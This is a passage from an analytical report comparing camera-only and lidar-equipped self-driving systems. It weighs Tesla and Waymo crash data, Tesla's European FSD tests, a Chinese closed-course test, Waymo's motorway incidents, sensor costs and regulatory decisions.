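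That makes about 12 crashes per million miles, but this figure isn't comparable with Waymo's 0.67, which counts only crashes with injuries. Motorhead mentions one driverless crash that put someone in hospital. A single injury crash in 2 million miles is consistent with a true rate anywhere between one in 360,000 miles and one in 80 million miles, a range that includes Waymo's rate of one in 1.5 million.

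Many of the reported crashes also provide little evidence about perception in bad conditions. Loynds describes eight involving the Cybercab, four of them with a human supervisor. In one, another vehicle hit the Cybercab from behind. Others involved a pothole at 5 mph and a drop off a kerb at 3 mph. The one that sounds most serious was a collision with a car at 53 mph in Florida, for which the report lists injuries as unknown. In five robotaxi crashes, according to Motorhead, a remote operator was driving. Four of those cars had stopped or couldn't continue by themselves before the operator took over, but the software didn't cause the collisions.

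Companies have to report crashes but not miles driven. IIHS found that only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage, which made it impossible to calculate crash rates for the others.

### Tesla's tests in six European cities

Between June and November 2025, Tesla drove FSD (Supervised) along fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris and Rome, with a trained safety driver. Each junction, crossing or sign on the route counted as a test, and the car passed if the driver didn't need to intervene. Adding up Tesla's tables gives these totals:

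| Conditions | Tests | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 233,021 | 99.0% |
| Daytime | 161,104 | 99.1% |
| All other times | 71,917 | 98.9% |
| Rain | 21,390 | 99.3% |

The third row is the total minus the daytime tests, so it includes night, twilight and any drives without a recorded time. Neither rain nor time of day made much difference, which is good evidence that the cameras can cope with ordinary rain and city lighting.

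The study is smaller than its number of tests suggests. The cars completed 611 runs, about 14,200 miles at the stated route lengths, and failed 2,267 tests, or one every six miles. Tesla recorded no safety-critical event, but that distance is only enough to rule out a rate above about one per 4,700 miles. The lowest pass rates were 93%, for stop signs and for staying out of bus lanes, and those failures probably have more to do with road rules than with poor light. City routes also tend to lack the hardest case for a camera, a pedestrian in dark clothing on a fast, unlit road.

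Tesla reports 40 to 69% fewer major collisions for American customers using FSD (Supervised) than for those driving manually with active safety features on. The comparison does not control for weather or light. A person also supervised FSD throughout, so the figures measure the car and driver together.

### When fewer sensors do better

In July 2025 the Chinese car site Dongchedi and the state broadcaster CCTV published a test of 36 cars with driver assistance on a closed motorway, with some of the hazards staged at night. Tesla's Model 3 and Model X, which have no lidar, did best, each passing five of the six scenarios. Many of the Chinese cars they beat have lidar. The Subaru Forester's earlier win in the American night braking test was a similar result on a smaller scale.

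With only six scenarios, luck can play a large part. If each car had one run at each scenario, a car with a 60% chance of passing each one would pass five or more about 23% of the time. The cars also differed in software, brakes and tyres as well as sensors. The result is still strong evidence against ranking cars by their sensor lists, because many cars with lidar failed in situations that a car without it handled. It doesn't show that Tesla's cars would have gained nothing from lidar.

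Waymo's trouble on motorways supports the same conclusion. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, Sataua reports. Separately, a Waymo tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Lidar can measure the position of a traffic cone or a patrol car to within centimetres, so the cars probably detected them and misjudged what they meant. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier pause, and the changes Waymo made then didn't solve the problem.

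Waymo said no one was hurt, but California barred its driverless cars from motorways on 11 November, and the company then stopped motorway rides in every market, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Fleets also differ from private cars in this way, as a handful of mistakes in one state led to the loss of a service in others. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that robotaxis will need to be "magnitudes safer" than people if they are to expand.

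### What the extra sensors cost

The cost of lidar was once a decisive argument against it. The sensors on Boss, the car that won the American military's 2007 contest, cost more than $250,000, according to Miller. In November 2024 the Chinese manufacturer Hesai announced that its next lidar for ordinary cars would sell for less than $200. A robotaxi needs several lidars, some with a longer range than Hesai's, as well as radar, wiring, cleaning equipment and more computing power, so the full set costs much more than a single cheap lidar.

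Robotaxis can spread the cost of this equipment over many miles. If one lasts 300,000 miles, the $100,000 that a Waymo's sensors and computers might have cost in 2019 comes to 33 cents a mile. The upper projection for a full set of sensors by 2030 is $3,000, or 1 cent a mile.

The lower price also makes the sensors easier to justify on safety grounds. One cent a mile is $10 million per billion miles, and the American transport department values preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so preventing about one death per billion miles would justify the cost. About 12 people die on American roads in that distance, about two of them pedestrians. At the 2019 price of 33 cents a mile, the sensors would have had to prevent about 25 deaths per billion miles, more than human drivers cause, so safety alone couldn't have justified the cost.

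Tesla's economic case is different because it sells cars to the public. An extra $2,500 per car on three million cars is $7.5 billion, and many of the owners would never use the automated driving. According to Miller, Tesla reasons that cheaper cars sell in larger numbers, collect more data and so improve the networks. In 2019 Tesla had over a billion miles of data from cars with Autopilot, compared with Waymo's 10 million. Elon Musk also favours simplicity because fewer parts can then fail. The data argument is strong for rare objects and odd road layouts, but weaker for dense fog, because more training examples can't recover light that didn't reach the lens.

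### What makers and regulators choose

Companies have not settled on one set of sensors. In February 2025, China's BYD announced three versions of its driver assistance system, with cameras and radar on cheaper cars and one or more lidars on more expensive ones. Volvo made lidar standard on its electric EX90, then dropped it for the 2026 model year after a dispute with its supplier. XPeng removed lidar from its cars, while Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, added thermal cameras to its lidar and radar.

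American regulators mostly judge what a car does and leave the choice of sensors to its maker. The federal braking rule works this way, and so does California's order against Waymo, which stays in force until the company can show that its cars safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. A day after the Cybercab began carrying passengers, NHTSA was in contact with Tesla and evaluating the car's introduction (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*). The agency's separate defect investigation concerns the warnings Tesla's supervised cars give in poor visibility. State permits also affect where fleets can run. According to Motorhead, Waymo and Zoox are allowed to sell driverless rides in California, but Tesla is not.

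In Europe, Tesla applied for approval of FSD (Supervised) under Article 39, a route for technology that doesn't fit the existing rules. It asked for five exemptions from the regulation on driver assistance, including ones for manoeuvres that the car starts by itself and for driving above the detected speed limit to match other traffic. None concerns the lack of lidar or radar, so the obstacle there was how the car behaves and how it supervises its driver. In China, XPeng's robotaxi has been approved for all of Guangzhou, so at least one large city will accept a driverless service without lidar.
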